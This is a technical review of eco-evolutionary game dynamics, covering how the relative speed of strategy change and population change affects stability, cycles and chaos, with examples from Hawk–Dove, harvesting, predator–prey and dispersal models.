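Cortez, Weitz and Ellner acknowledge in *Comparing the Eco-Coevolutionary Dynamics and the Eco-Evolutionary Dynamics of Predator-Prey Systems* that evolution in nature is not nearly instantaneous, but they expect the fast limit to be informative about slower evolution, and a comparison supports them. According to Piltz, Veerman and colleagues (2016), in *A Predator-2 Prey Fast-Slow Dynamical System for Rapid Predator Evolution*, Cortez and Ellner's approach can preserve the qualitative behaviour of an earlier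 model in which prey evolution and population change had comparable speeds. Their approach also reproduces cycles in which predators are most numerous when prey are scarcest, unlike the corresponding model without rapid evolution.

Rapid prey evolution can be hard to detect from population counts. *Effects of rapid prey evolution on predator-prey cycles* describes "cryptic" cycles, in which edible prey increase as inedible prey decline, and vice versa, so the total number of prey hardly changes. Even when a prey population's size is constant, its ESS may still be moving.

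When predators and prey both evolve fast, there may be no attracting ESS to follow. Cortez and colleagues found that one species can become trapped at a fitness minimum, where every nearby trait value would do better than the current one. The average trait stays there because fitness has no slope at a minimum, and if the average strays, the other species can respond in a way that makes fitness rise back towards the original value. Rare mutants would still do better there, so the trait value is attracting but not an ESS. They also found cases in which both species are at fitness maxima but the pair of maxima is unstable, so neither species is held there even though both resist mutants. Models that let only one species evolve do not predict these outcomes.

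A single species can also lack an ESS to follow, as in standard rock–paper–scissors, where the frequencies keep circling. Population growth then depends on the average of h over a circuit, which can vary with the size of the circuit and hence with the starting frequencies. If a loss lowers payoff by more than a win raises it, the frequencies spiral outwards. The population then spends longer near each pure strategy with each successive circuit, so even the average of h over time may never converge.

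### The delay when the favoured strategy is rare

An ESS can exist and attract while a population takes a very long time to get there. Suppose that strategies spread by inheritance or copying and that one of them has a constant growth advantage s. The ratio of its users to everyone else, x/(1 − x), then grows exponentially at rate s. Going from a share of one in a million to one half takes

ln(999,999)/s ≈ 14/s.

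With an advantage of 0.1 a year, a strategy that starts at one in a million takes about 138 years to reach half the population, and it remains below 1% for the first 92. Starting from 1%, it would take only 46 years.

Piltz and colleagues show the effect of such delays in a predator that feeds on two prey species and whose diet evolves fast. While the predator eats only one species, the other multiplies unchecked. The predator would benefit from switching as soon as the neglected species is the more rewarding one, but in one of the cycles they construct, it switches only when that species is seven to eight times as abundant as the other, after adjusting for their food value. In another cycle, the ratio is about 22 for switches in one direction and 45 for switches in the other. They prove only that solutions of the full model stay near such a cycle for a certain time, and some of the cycles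 they construct might not repeat exactly.

Raising k does not always shorten the delay. Suppose half the population uses a strategy whose growth rate is 0.1 a year below its rival's for 50 years and 0.1 above it afterwards. At k = 1 its share falls to 0.7% and then takes 50 years to return to one half. At k = 10 it recovers ten times as fast, but its share has fallen to about 2 × 10⁻²², so it again needs 50 years. No animal population is large enough to contain so small a share, so in practice the strategy would disappear. If mutation or immigration keeps its share from falling below one in a million, the delay is about 14 years at k = 10 and 1.4 years at k = 100. Fast adaptation by inheritance or copying therefore depends on a source of rare types, while individuals that respond directly to their surroundings, like Křivan's prey, don't need one.

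In the nest-site game, the initial share of Hawks can decide which joint equilibrium the population reaches. If the population starts at 0.1K with k = 5 and half of the animals are Hawks, it ends at 0.37K and consists entirely of Hawks, as it did at k = 100. If instead only one animal in a million is a Hawk, Doves fill more than three quarters of the habitat before Hawks reach 10% of the population. The habitat is then too crowded for Hawks to take over, and the population ends at 0.9K with one third Hawks.

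## Stability analysis when the two rates are comparable

Near a joint equilibrium, the equations for the strategy mix and the population size are simple enough to solve together at any speed ratio k. The solution gives a short test of whether k affects stability.

### The stability test

Take a joint equilibrium at which both strategies are present. Let u be a small deviation in the frequency x and v a small deviation in the population size N. To a first approximation, the two equations become

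du/dt = k(au + bv)

dv/dt = cu + dv.

The self-effects a and d measure how frequency and population size, respectively, affect their own growth. The cross-effects are b, from population size to frequency, and c, from frequency to population size. In terms of the original functions, a and b are x(1 − x) times the slopes of g in x and N, and c and d are N times the slopes of h in x and N.

The eigenvalues of this pair of equations solve

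λ² − (ka + d)λ + k(ad − bc) = 0.

The two eigenvalues have sum ka + d and product k(ad − bc). Every small deviation dies away if ad − bc is positive and ka + d is negative. Because k is positive, changing it can change the sign of the sum but not the sign of the product.

The sign of a has a meaning of its own. If a is negative, a strategy's advantage falls as it becomes more common at a fixed population size, so the mixture is an ESS at the current population size. If a is positive, the mixture is a threshold between two pure ESSs. When ad − bc is positive, there are four cases:

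| Self-effect of frequency, a | Self-effect of population size, d | ESS at the current population size? | Speeds at which the equilibrium attracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Negative | Yes | All |
| Negative | Positive | Yes | k above d/\|a\| |
| Positive | Negative | No | k below \|d\|/a |
| Positive | Positive | No | None |

If ad − bc is negative, the equilibrium is unstable at every speed. If it is zero, the test is inconclusive. The value is zero with the logistic crowding that halts selection at carrying capacity, where every mixture is an equilibrium.

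At the two thresholds in the table, the population circles the equilibrium. Beyond them the circles widen, often into a lasting cycle. Mathematicians call this change a Hopf bifurcation.

### Reading stability from the two nullclines

Argasinski and Broom (2017) derive equivalent conditions in terms of the slopes of the frequency and density nullclines. On a graph with N on the vertical axis, these slopes are −a/b and −c/d. If crowding lowers both population growth and the advantage of the strategy whose frequency is x, ad − bc is positive when the density nullcline has the greater slope.

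The slopes explain why the two mixed equilibria of the nest-site game differ in stability. At one third Hawks, an extra percentage point of Hawks lowers the supported population size, which raises the ESS by 0.59 points, less than the original increase. At 80% Hawks, the same change raises the ESS by 1.41 points, so that mixture is unstable. Both self-effects are negative at both equilibria, so the speed ratio doesn't affect the stability of either.

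Crowding destabilises the 80% mixture, but it can also stabilise a mixture that is not an ESS. Argasinski and Broom construct an example in which type 1 has 2x/3 more births than type 2, where x is the share of type 1, and a death rate that is higher by 1/3. Crowding multiplies births by 1 − N/K, so

g = (2x/3)(1 − N/K) − 1/3.

Without crowding, type 1 spreads if it makes up more than half of the population and declines if it makes up less. With crowding, there is a joint equilibrium where type 1 makes up two thirds of the population and the population is at a quarter of carrying capacity. If type 1 becomes more common there, total births increase and the population grows. Crowding then reduces births, which are type 1's only advantage, so type 1's share falls.

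In this example a is 1/9 and d is −4/27, so the equilibrium attracts if k is below 4/3. Plain inheritance (k = 1) is slow enough, but the equilibrium would repel if strategies changed 40% faster. At k = 1, a small deviation circles the equilibrium about once every 49 units of time and shrinks to 40% of its size on each circuit.

The stability test covers only small disturbances. Argasinski and Broom's simulations show that many populations that start small go extinct instead of reaching this equilibrium. In these populations, type 1 is too rare to spread, and type 2 cannot reproduce without it.

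### An ESS that slow adaptation misses

According to the table, slow adaptation can destabilise an ESS only if d is positive. In that case, population size would move away from its equilibrium if the mix of strategies stayed fixed, so only changes in the mix can keep it there.

Suppose that animals find more food per head in a larger population, perhaps because they hunt together. In the Hawk–Dove game, let the value of the prize be V = 2n, where n is the population size in some convenient unit, and let C be 4. With payoffs as growth rates and a death rate of 3/8 from other causes,

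g = n − 2x

h = n − 2x² − 3/8.

At population size n, the ESS share of Hawks is n/2, up to a maximum of 1. There is a joint equilibrium at n = 1.5 with 75% Hawks. If the population grows beyond this size, prizes become more valuable, so the share of Hawks rises and their injuries reduce growth. This returns the population to equilibrium only if the share of Hawks rises quickly enough.

Here a is −0.375, d is 1.5 and ad − bc is 0.28, so the equilibrium is stable only if k is above 4. Under plain inheritance, a population slightly above 1.5 grows too fast for its Hawks to restrain it and keeps growing until something outside the model stops it. A population slightly below 1.5 has too many Hawks for its size, and their share falls too slowly to keep it from dying out. The mixture passes the ESS test at its own population size throughout.

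### A harvesting game in which fast adaptation leads to cycles

The fishing game of Tilman and colleagues falls under the opposite case. Harvesters use either low or high effort, and the fish stock replaces population size. Let x be the share of harvesters who use low effort. The stock's growth rate and the harvest efficiency are both set to 1, and the two effort levels are 0.2 and 0.8. The stock then settles at 80% of its carrying capacity if everyone uses low effort and at 20% if everyone uses high effort. The index n runs from 0 when the stock is at 20% of carrying capacity to 1 when it is at 80%.

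Tilman and colleagues describe payoffs through the incentives to lead or follow a change. When fish are plentiful, the first harvester to switch to high effort leads a "gold rush", and those who switch after nearly everyone else has done so follow it. When fish are scarce, harvesters can lead or follow an "environmental movement" towards low effort in the same way. Let both incentives to lead be 1 and both incentives to follow be 3. Then

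g = (1 − n)(1 + 2x) − n(3 − 2x) = 1 + 2x − 4n,

and the stock index changes at the rate (0.2 + 0.6n)(x − n). Both are zero at x = n = ½. The self-effects there are a = ½ and d = −½, the cross-effects are b = −1 and c = ½, and ad − bc is ¼. Since ka + d equals (k − 1)/2, the equilibrium attracts if k is below 1. For Tilman and colleagues' own speed parameter, which is 1/k, the critical value is also 1.

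The change is abrupt. At k = 0.5, a small deviation shrinks to 9% of its size with each circuit, whereas at k = 2 it grows almost elevenfold with each circuit until the population reaches a lasting cycle.

The ESSs at each stock level explain the cycle. Harvesters gain more by following a switch in effort than by leading it, so at a fixed stock each kind of effort becomes more attractive as it spreads. Low effort is the only ESS when n is below ¼, and high effort is the only ESS when n is above ¾. Between these levels both are ESSs, but the mixture that separates them is not. If harvesters respond quickly and directly to payoffs, they keep to low effort while the stock recovers, switch to high effort when n reaches ¾, and switch back when n has fallen to ¼. The stock then moves between 35% and 65% of its carrying capacity. The same kind of hysteresis occurs in Křivan's model of prey that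 use a refuge.

If harvesters imitate each other instead, hardly anyone is using the less common effort level when it becomes more profitable, so each switch comes late. In the limit of very fast imitation, with no outside source of the rare strategy, the stock falls to about 23% of carrying capacity before low effort spreads, then recovers to nearly 80% before high effort spreads.

Here, a slowly adapting population settles at a joint equilibrium with the stock, at which the two strategies are equally common. This equal mixture is not an ESS at any stock level. If the stock stayed at n = ½, a small excess of either strategy would grow. The excess shrinks only because the stock responds sooner than the harvesters do.

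### Which incentives make speed matter

If the incentive to follow is F and the incentive to lead is L, the same calculation gives a = (F − L)/4, and the equilibrium loses stability at k = 2/(F − L). With F = 2 and L = 1, the threshold rises to k = 2. With F = L, no speed causes cycles.

The ordinary harvesting model has F = L, because the profit from extra effort depends only on the stock and not on what others do. Tilman and colleagues found that this model never cycles, even though it seems natural for harvesters to overshoot and cut back repeatedly. Cycles also do not appear when larger harvests lower the price of fish, because high effort then becomes less attractive as it spreads, which keeps *a* negative. Cycles can appear when harvesters learn from others who use the same method, since each method then becomes more profitable as it spreads.

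Based on their model rather than field observations, Tilman and colleagues expect grasses and legumes to meet the conditions for cycles. Legumes have an advantage in poor soil because bacteria in their roots fix nitrogen, but some of this nitrogen gradually enriches the soil, which favours grasses. An established species usually spreads more easily than a newcomer can invade, so the incentive to follow exceeds the incentive to lead. Whether the plants cycle should then depend on how slowly nitrogen leaks into the soil.

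In another of their examples, the environment contains a pollutant that decays, and low emissions by everyone are an ESS when the environment is clean. According to the stability test, a mixed equilibrium with 41% low emitters becomes unstable when k rises above about 3.8. At somewhat higher speeds, populations either cycle or reach the clean state in which everyone emits little, depending on where they start. At still higher speeds, the cycle disappears and every population reaches the clean state. Fast adaptation in this example therefore destabilizes the mixed equilibrium but brings more populations to an ESS.

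### Environments that do not regulate themselves

In an earlier model by Weitz and colleagues, speed had no effect on whether cycles persist, and Tilman and colleagues explain the discrepancy. In Weitz's model, one strategy improves the environment and the other degrades it, but the environment neither recovers nor decays by itself. At a joint equilibrium, the two strategies' effects on the environment cancel regardless of its state, so d is zero. The sum of the eigenvalues is then ka, and changing k cannot change its sign.

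Tilman and colleagues derive Weitz's model as a limiting case of an environment with many parts, each of which changes state at some threshold value of x. For example, individual fish might switch between hiding and being active depending on how their predators feed. If all the thresholds are the same, d is zero. If they are spread evenly over a range of width w around ½, the payoffs of the harvesting game above give a stable equilibrium for k below w/2. This limit is 0.5 for w = 1 and 0.05 for w = 0.1. It falls to zero as w does, so when w is zero the equilibrium is not stable at any speed. Stability is therefore exactly independent of speed only in the special case where the thresholds do not vary.

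Random fluctuations can change the sign of *a*. *Fluctuating resource availability stabilizes coexistence beyond the oscillatory tragedy of the commons* (Chen, Guan and Wu, 2026) adds noise to the amount of resource that individuals can use in Weitz's model. The noise averages zero, but its average effect on reproduction is not zero, because an individual's chance of reproducing does not rise in proportion to its payoff. In the resulting equation, the noise adds a term proportional to ½ − x to the advantage of cooperators, who restore the resource. This term favours whichever strategy is in the minority.

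In a version with a prisoner's dilemma, where a is zero without noise, any amount of noise makes the equilibrium attracting. When a is positive without noise, the noise must exceed a threshold to have this effect. For one set of payoffs, with cooperators restoring the resource as fast as defectors consume it, Chen and colleagues' formula gives a threshold standard deviation of about 0.68. That is very large for a resource measured from 0 to 1, and the model allows the available amount to go below 0 or above 1. In their simulations with 40,000 individuals, a still changed sign near the predicted point.

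Chen and colleagues also found that the cycle can be large as soon as the equilibrium loses stability. If cooperators restore the resource at twice the rate at which defectors consume it, reducing the noise below its threshold produces a small cycle that then expands rapidly. If cooperators restore it at 0.9 times the defectors' rate, crossing the threshold immediately produces wide swings in which each strategy nearly disappears in turn.

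Speed also matters when the environment consists of the relationships between individuals. Betz, Fu and Masuda (2026), in *Evolutionary games on networks with negative edge-based environmental feedback*, give each pair of individuals its own environment, either rich or depleted. Cooperation tends to enrich the environment, but a rich environment rewards defection, while a depleted one rewards cooperation. At each step, either an individual imitates a neighbour or some of the environments change.

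When everyone interacts with everyone else, the main mixed equilibrium repels if environments change too rarely and attracts above a threshold rate of change. Stronger selection raises this threshold. This fits the case in which a is positive and d is negative, because stronger selection makes people copy successful neighbours more reliably and so raises k. With strong selection and 5% of steps devoted to the environment, the calculated path alternates between long periods of nearly full cooperation and nearly full defection. Betz and colleagues found that when people have few neighbours, these oscillations can give way to a steady, intermediate level of cooperation.

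### Payoffs that set carrying capacities

Growth rates can also decide whether a mixture attracts. Novak, Chatterjee and Nowak (2013), in *Density games*, assume that a successful strategy tolerates more crowding instead of growing faster. Type i grows at the per-head rate rᵢ(1 − N/Kᵢ), where its carrying capacity Kᵢ is its average payoff. They use the following payoffs:

| | Against type 1 | Against type 2 |
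|---|---|---|
| **Type 1** | 0.8 | 10 |
| **Type 2** | 1 | 9 |

Each type has the higher payoff when the other is common, as in the Hawk–Dove game. A mixture with five sixths type 1 is an ESS, and under the replicator equation a population containing both types always converges to it. In the density game, both types have a carrying capacity of 2.33 at this mixture, whatever their growth rates.

With r₁ = 1, however, Novak and colleagues found that the mixture loses stability when r₂ exceeds 4.46. At r₂ = 5 the population follows a lasting cycle. The determinant, the counterpart of k(ad − bc), is positive for all growth rates, so only the sum of the eigenvalues can change sign.

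The reason is how the types respond to crowding. An increase in type 1 lowers both carrying capacities, but it lowers type 1's by 15% more. If the growth rates are equal, type 1's growth therefore falls more and its share drops back. But a fast-growing type responds more strongly when the population exceeds its carrying capacity. Once r₂ is more than 1.15 times r₁, type 2's growth falls more and *a* becomes positive. Self-regulation of population size then keeps the mixture stable until r₂ reaches 4.46.

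Passing the payoff test does not guarantee stability here, because the payoffs are carrying capacities and fitness also depends on the growth rates. Unlike k, each growth rate sets the speed of one type. Multiplying both growth rates by the same factor changes only the time scale, but changing k can change stability. At r₂ = 2, the mixture is an attractor under plain inheritance but would become a repeller if the frequencies changed more than 2.9 times as fast. Novak and colleagues obtained the same conditions on payoffs with a different formula for crowding, although cycles began at different growth rates.

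### Movement between patches

When animals choose where to live, the strategy is a patch and k is the speed of dispersal. Cressman and Křivan (2013), in *Two-patch population models with adaptive dispersal*, studied two species that both move towards the patch where their fitness is higher. They proved that such movement, however fast, cannot destabilise a predator–prey equilibrium that is stable without it. It can, however, destabilise an otherwise stable equilibrium between two competing species.

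Suppose that two competing species, A and B, each have one unit of animals in each of two patches at equilibrium. In patch 1, an additional B harms A three times as much as an additional A does, while an additional A harms B a fifth as much as an additional B does. In patch 2, the roles are reversed. The product of the two relative effects is 0.6 in each patch. Since this is below 1, births and deaths alone bring each patch back to equilibrium after a small disturbance.

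If a few A move from patch 2 to patch 1 and equally many B move the other way, A does better in patch 1, because having fewer of its strong competitor B there outweighs the extra crowding by its own species. B does better in patch 2 for the same reason, so the two species continue to move apart. With slow dispersal, the total population grows in response to this separation and reverses it. If the net number of animals that move per unit of time is δ times the difference in growth rates between the patches, the equilibrium loses stability when δ exceeds 5/3.

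For predators and prey, the cross-effects have opposite signs because predators gain from moving towards prey, while prey gain from moving away from predators. Adding the effects across the two patches cannot change those signs. For competitors, the cross-effects have the same sign and stability depends on their sizes, so a condition that holds in each patch can fail when the patches are combined. This explains why the two cases differ when dispersal is fast, and Cressman and Křivan's proof extends the predator–prey result to every dispersal speed.

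Testing one species at a time would miss the problem in the example, because displaced A do better by returning if all the B stay where they are, and displaced B do better by returning if all the A stay. Křivan, Cressman and Schneider (2008) consider the "two-species ESS" a promising concept for games of this kind. It requires that, after any small joint change in the two distributions, at least one species gains by moving back.

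*Effects of animal dispersal on harvesting with protected areas* (Křivan and Jana, 2014) cites Takeuchi's proof that when a single species moves randomly between two patches, any equilibrium with both patches occupied is stable at every movement speed. Random movement does, however, change the equilibrium. If the patches can support 150 and 50 fish and there is no harvesting, the total population is 200 without movement and 150 when fish move very fast and with equal probability in both directions. The rule that speed does not change the equilibria doesn't apply here, because it assumes that strategies stop changing when their payoffs are equal, and fish that move randomly keep moving even then.

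### More than two variables

Křivan and Jana compare very slow and very fast movement and suggest that if both lead to the same predictions, intermediate speeds probably do too. With one frequency and one population size, this is correct for the stability of an equilibrium, because if a and d are both negative, ka + d is negative at every k. The inference can fail with three variables.

Suppose that bold foraging helps prey to multiply, that more prey support more predators, and that more predators make boldness less profitable. Let x, y and z be small deviations in the share of bold prey, the number of prey and the number of predators:

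dx/dt = k(−x − Lz)

dy/dt = x − y

dz/dt = y − z.

This simplified loop leaves out the prey that predators eat. Every self-effect is negative, and L measures how strongly predators discourage boldness. The equilibrium is stable if L is less than 2(1 + k)²/k. With L = 10, it is stable when k is below 0.38 or above 2.62 and unstable in between. With either the slow or the fast approximation, we would correctly find a stable equilibrium but miss the oscillations at comparable speeds.

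These oscillations arise because each variable responds with a delay. When the three delays are similar, they can add up until the correction arrives at the wrong time and reinforces the deviation. If boldness changes much faster or much more slowly than the other variables, the correction is either prompt enough or weak enough for deviations to die away. The two-variable test checks only the sum and product of two eigenvalues, so it has no counterpart to this effect. Three variables require an additional condition, and each further variable makes the conditions more complicated. Betz and colleagues' model has four variables even when everyone interacts with everyone else, so they calculated its eigenvalues numerically. Xu and colleagues' predator-prey model also has four variables (two frequencies and two population sizes).

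Sometimes a larger model reduces to the two-variable test. In *Adaptive dynamics of eco-evolutionary repeated games* (2026), some equilibria form a continuous line, and only two eigenvalues determine whether a population returns to that line. If their product is positive, cycles can begin when their sum changes sign.

Additional variables also allow new kinds of motion. On a graph of x against N, two paths can never cross, so a population that neither settles nor grows without limit must approach a cycle or a loop that connects several equilibria. With three variables, paths can pass over and under each other. *Investigating the impact of environmental feedback on the optional prisoner's dilemma* (Shuvo and Kabir, 2024) models players who may also abstain from the game and whose behaviour changes their environment. The strategies coexist steadily, oscillate or behave chaotically, depending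 on the strength of the environmental feedback.

Wang's *A two-patch predator-prey model with adaptive habitancy of predators* considers a case that Cressman and Křivan's proof does not cover, because the populations in one of the two patches would cycle in isolation. In simulations, predators that moved towards the better patch could stabilise the whole system, whether their adaptation was weak or strong. Under other conditions, their movement added a second frequency to an existing cycle, so the combined motion might never repeat exactly.

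## Computer simulations: finite populations, chance and chaos

The two-variable stability test covers only small disturbances. For larger disturbances and larger systems, researchers often choose starting values and use a computer to solve the equations step by step. They also simulate separate individuals, drawing each birth, death or change of strategy at random. These simulations include the effects of chance, which equations for very large populations leave out.

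### Predators and prey that move or wait

Xu and colleagues simulate predators and prey that are each either mobile or sessile (staying in one place). The mobile share of each species and the two population sizes change together. The parameter u sets how fast the prey's mix of strategies changes, and v does the same for the predators. In the main example, predators hunt best when they behave differently from their prey. Each entry below is a predator's catch per unit of time when the prey in that column have a density of 1.

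| | Mobile prey | Sessile prey |
|---|---|---|
| **Mobile predator** | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| **Sessile predator** | 1.3 | 0.2 |

When most predators are mobile, prey do better by moving too. Once most prey are mobile, sessile predators do better, which favours sessile prey and then mobile predators again. Under the replicator equation with fixed population sizes, the shares of mobile prey and mobile predators cycle forever around 54% and 46%, respectively.

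Xu and colleagues then let the population sizes vary. In their simulations with linear predation, where catches are proportional to prey density, all four quantities settled: the shares at the mixture at the centre of the circles, and the population sizes at the values this mixture supports.

Strategies and population sizes can be analysed separately because they have little effect on each other. The number of predators scales the payoff difference between mobile and sessile prey, and the number of prey does the same for predators. Population sizes therefore change how fast the mix of strategies changes, but not the mix at which payoffs are equal. The mix also has little effect on population sizes, because the average catch rate falls by only 3% if the mobile share is 10 percentage points too high in both species.

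Xu and colleagues proved only part of this result. The linear approximation near the equilibrium is inconclusive, because in it the shares circle without getting closer or farther away. For u = v = 1 (plain inheritance), they constructed a quantity that never increases and is smallest at the joint equilibrium. They also proved that prey density converges and that the whole system keeps returning arbitrarily close to the equilibrium. This implies that the whole system converges, since it could not move away again without the quantity rising. For other speeds, the evidence comes from simulations.

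Convergence can be very slow. Xu and colleagues plotted the shares over 100,000 units of time, or about 9,000 circuits. Deviations in the shares affect prey density only through their product, so the damping weakens as the shares approach equilibrium. For the values above, a swing of 10 percentage points in the prey's mobile share shrinks by only about 5% in the first 100 units, so a short run would look like an endless cycle. The swing takes about 2,800 units to fall to 5 points and another 11,000 to fall to 2.5. Xu and colleagues expect that in a finite population, chance would keep the system from settling exactly and would probably eliminate a strategy or a species.

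In other runs, individuals leaned towards their current best response, and the system settled sooner. But the speed parameters in those runs were 20 instead of 1, so the faster settling could be due to the rule, the higher speeds, or both.

Xu and colleagues have a proof that covers every speed of adaptation when one strategy is dominant, meaning that it does better whatever the other species does. For example, if mobile predators catch mobile prey at a rate of 1.6 instead of 0.2, predators do better by moving, and prey do better by staying still once the predators move. The system reaches this pair of strategies if predators can survive on sessile prey. If they cannot, they die out. Mobility then no longer affects the prey's fitness, so the prey's mix of strategies stays at whatever value it has reached.

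### Saturating predation and chaos

Xu and colleagues also analysed saturating predation, in which handling time limits each predator's intake. For a simplified case in which mobile predators catch only sessile prey and sessile predators catch only mobile prey, they proved that the mixed equilibrium is unstable for every positive handling time and every choice of u and v.

The cause is safety in numbers, as in Křivan's refuge model, but here it applies only among prey with the same strategy. Each prey strategy becomes slightly safer as it spreads, which pushes the shares away from equilibrium. The share of a predator strategy has no direct effect on its own growth that could offset this. With catch rates of 1.5 and 1.3, a handling time of 0.25 and u = v = 1, a small deviation in the shares grows by about 84% with each cycle.

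The proof does not show where the system goes after leaving the equilibrium. In simulations with the replicator equation and u = v = 1, the outcome depended on the handling time:

| Handling time | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 0.14 | Regular cycles |
| 0.14 to 0.86 | Regular cycles at some values, apparent chaos at others |
| 0.86 to 1.41 | Cycles in which nearly all prey are mobile, then nearly all sessile |
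| 1.41 to 3.09 | Predators die out after the prey have become mobile |
| Above 3.09 | Predators die out before the prey's mix changes much |

In a chaotic system, tiny differences between two starting points grow until the runs no longer resemble each other. Xu and colleagues estimated the average rate of this growth in a second set of runs, in which mobile predators could also catch some mobile prey. The rate was positive for most of the values they tried, which indicates chaos. The estimates come from runs of finite length, so they are good evidence but not proof. All the chaotic runs used u = v = 1, so they do not show whether faster or slower adaptation would remove the chaos.

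Replacing the replicator equation with a rule under which individuals tended to switch to their best response removed most of the chaos. The system then mostly followed simple cycles, and predators survived at all handling times up to 3.09. Both rules have the same speed near the equilibrium in these runs. But when the better strategy is rare, few predators adopt it under the replicator equation. They switch sooner under the best-response rule, which can save them from extinction.

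Saturation can also create two possible outcomes where linear predation has one. In another example, mobile predators catch mobile prey at a rate of 0.6 and sessile prey at 0.55. At handling times above about 0.21, the prey can end up either all sessile or all mobile, depending on the starting conditions. This result depends on the hard-to-justify assumption that the time a predator spends handling mobile prey does not reduce its catch of sessile prey. If handling either type took time away from catching both, saturation would lower both risks by the same factor, and sessile prey would always be safer.

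### Selection after only a few encounters

The replicator equation uses average payoffs, as if everyone met many opponents before selection acted. In *Time Scales in Evolutionary Dynamics* (2006), Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez drop this assumption. They draw s pairs at random from a population of constant size, and each pair plays once. One individual, chosen with probability proportional to its payoff, then reproduces, and its offspring replaces a randomly chosen individual. All payoffs return to zero before the next round. When s is small, selection acts after few encounters.

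With s = 1, only two individuals have a payoff when selection acts. If both use the same strategy, that strategy reproduces for certain, however well or badly the two did. Payoffs matter only when the strategies differ, and the one that earns more in that encounter is then more likely to reproduce. For strategies A and B, the expected change in the number of A-users in a large population is

x(1 − x)[E(A, B) − E(B, A)]/[E(A, B) + E(B, A)],

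where x is the frequency of A. The sign of this expression does not depend on x, so there can be no stable mixture and no threshold between two ESSs. The payoffs that A and B earn against their own kind have dropped out altogether.

The effect is strong in three games for which Roca and colleagues calculated the chances of each outcome, using exact formulas for a population of 100:

| Game | A against A | A against B | B against A | B against B | Favoured by average payoffs | Favoured at s = 1 |
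|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stag Hunt** | 1 | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.2 | A if above 49%, otherwise B | B |
| **Snowdrift** | 1 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.01 | A mixture with 19% A | B |
| **Harmony** | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.01 | A | B |

In the Stag Hunt, A is hunting stag and B is hunting hare. Two stag hunters earn five times as much as two hare hunters, but at s = 1 this gives them no advantage. When a stag hunter meets a hare hunter, the hare hunter reproduces about 99% of the time, so hare hunting takes over from almost any starting point. At s = 5 or 10 either strategy can win, but stag hunters need a larger initial share than they would if average payoffs decided the outcome.

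Snowdrift is a version of the Hawk–Dove game in which A is the Dove. At s = 100, populations stayed near the 19% mixture for a long time. At s = 10 they stayed near a lower share of A, and at s = 5 they drifted towards all B without lingering at any mixture.

Harmony is the most extreme case, because A earns more than B against either opponent. At s = 1, a population that starts with 90 A-users out of 100 still has less than a 2% chance of ending up all A.

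Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Evolutionary game theory: Temporal and spatial effects beyond replicator dynamics*, repeated the calculations for 10, 100 and 1,000 individuals. In the Harmony game, about ten encounters between one reproduction event and the next were enough to restore the usual result at every population size. In the Stag Hunt, it took about a hundred.

Roca and colleagues tested whether these results arise only because most individuals never play, by giving everyone some fitness that did not depend on the game. When this background contributed about as much as the game, the threshold in the Stag Hunt still shifted clearly, but by less. With a background ten times as large, reproduction was almost random. Poor sampling therefore matters most when a few encounters largely determine an individual's chance of reproducing.

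The direction of the effect also depends on who plays before selection acts. In earlier work by Robson and Vega-Redondo, described in the 2009 review, every player plays exactly one game before selection, and the population ends up hunting stag, the opposite of the result at s = 1. Miękisz later found that the outcome depended on population size and the mutation rate.

The ratio s compares selection with interaction, whereas k compares strategy change with population change. Population size is constant in these calculations, so they do not show what happens when k is large or small. A population could adapt slowly relative to its growth and still have few encounters between reproductions.

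### Random births and deaths

In a finite population without mutation, chance eventually eliminates one strategy even at a mixed ESS, but this can take a very long time. Roca and colleagues found that in the Snowdrift game with many encounters per reproduction, the average time until one strategy is lost grows exponentially with population size.

Chance can also favour a particular strategy. *Exploiting fast-variables to understand population dynamics and evolution* (Constable and McKane, 2017) considers two types with the same growth rate at every population size, one of which has higher birth and death rates. Without chance events, any mixture of the two would keep the same proportions.

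Suppose there are 50 individuals of each type. If chance adds ten fast-living individuals, the slow type's share falls to 45.5%. If chance removes ten instead, its share rises to 55.6%. The average is 50.5%, a slight gain for the slow type. Crowding then restores the usual total without changing the shares, so on average the slow type keeps this gain. Fluctuations in the slow type's numbers help the fast type in the same way, but they are smaller because the slow type has fewer births and deaths.

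The slow type's resulting growth advantage is twice the difference in birth rates, divided by the population size. With birth rates of 2 and 1.1, it is 0.018 in a population of 100 and 0.0000018 in a population of a million. An ordinary fitness difference can easily outweigh this advantage in a large population.

Constable and McKane also find that chance favours types that raise the population size. Suppose that free-riders can sustain a population of 100, while producers of a public good can sustain 200. If producing the good carries no disadvantage, so that both types have the same birth and death rates, each type's probability of taking over equals its initial share of the population. A single producer among free-riders therefore has a 1% probability of taking over, while a single free-rider among producers has a 0.5% probability.

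This asymmetry can outweigh a small growth disadvantage from production, even though free-riding is then the ESS at every population size. With a birth rate of 1, a producer is still more likely than a free-rider to invade as long as production lowers its growth rate by less than about 0.005. If both populations were ten times as large, the limit would be 0.0005.

In *Fixation probabilities in populations under demographic fluctuations*, Czuppon and Traulsen (2018) examine how chance interacts with a game when population size varies. In their model, a higher payoff against an opponent means a lower risk of dying in competition with it. They derive a formula for the probability that a type takes over when payoffs are nearly equal, and check it against averages from 100,000 simulations.

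If a population starts exactly at a mixed ESS, each type's chance of taking over equals its share, as it would without selection. A type that starts slightly below its ESS share has a better chance than its share, and one that starts slightly above has a worse chance. In coordination games these effects are reversed. A rare mutant's success depends mostly on its payoff against residents, because it meets few of its own kind. A mutant can therefore be likely to spread even if the population will be smaller once it has taken over.

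Czuppon and Traulsen also compared their formula with one based on time-scale separation, which assumes that population size changes faster than the mix of strategies. In games with a mixed equilibrium, the two gave very similar results, even though the habitat supported only about 50 individuals. They differed more when one strategy was dominant and the population started with ten individuals. So with weak selection, time-scale separation can work well even in small populations that fluctuate at random. The comparison does not cover strong selection, where their formula no longer applies.

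### Populations with mixed adaptation rates

A single speed ratio implies that everyone adapts equally fast. Masuda (2008), in *Oscillatory dynamics in evolutionary games are suppressed by heterogeneous adaptation rates*, divides a population of constant size into fast and slow imitators who play rock–paper–scissors with one another. A population with one adaptation rate circles the equal mixture of the three strategies forever in the standard game. Masuda proved that the mixture is attracting if the two rates differ.

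The proof assumes that players sometimes copy others who are doing no better than themselves. Fast imitators change strategy before slow ones, so the two groups develop different mixes of strategies. Copying between the groups then reduces this difference and damps the cycle. If both groups start with the same mix and adapt at the same rate, no difference develops.

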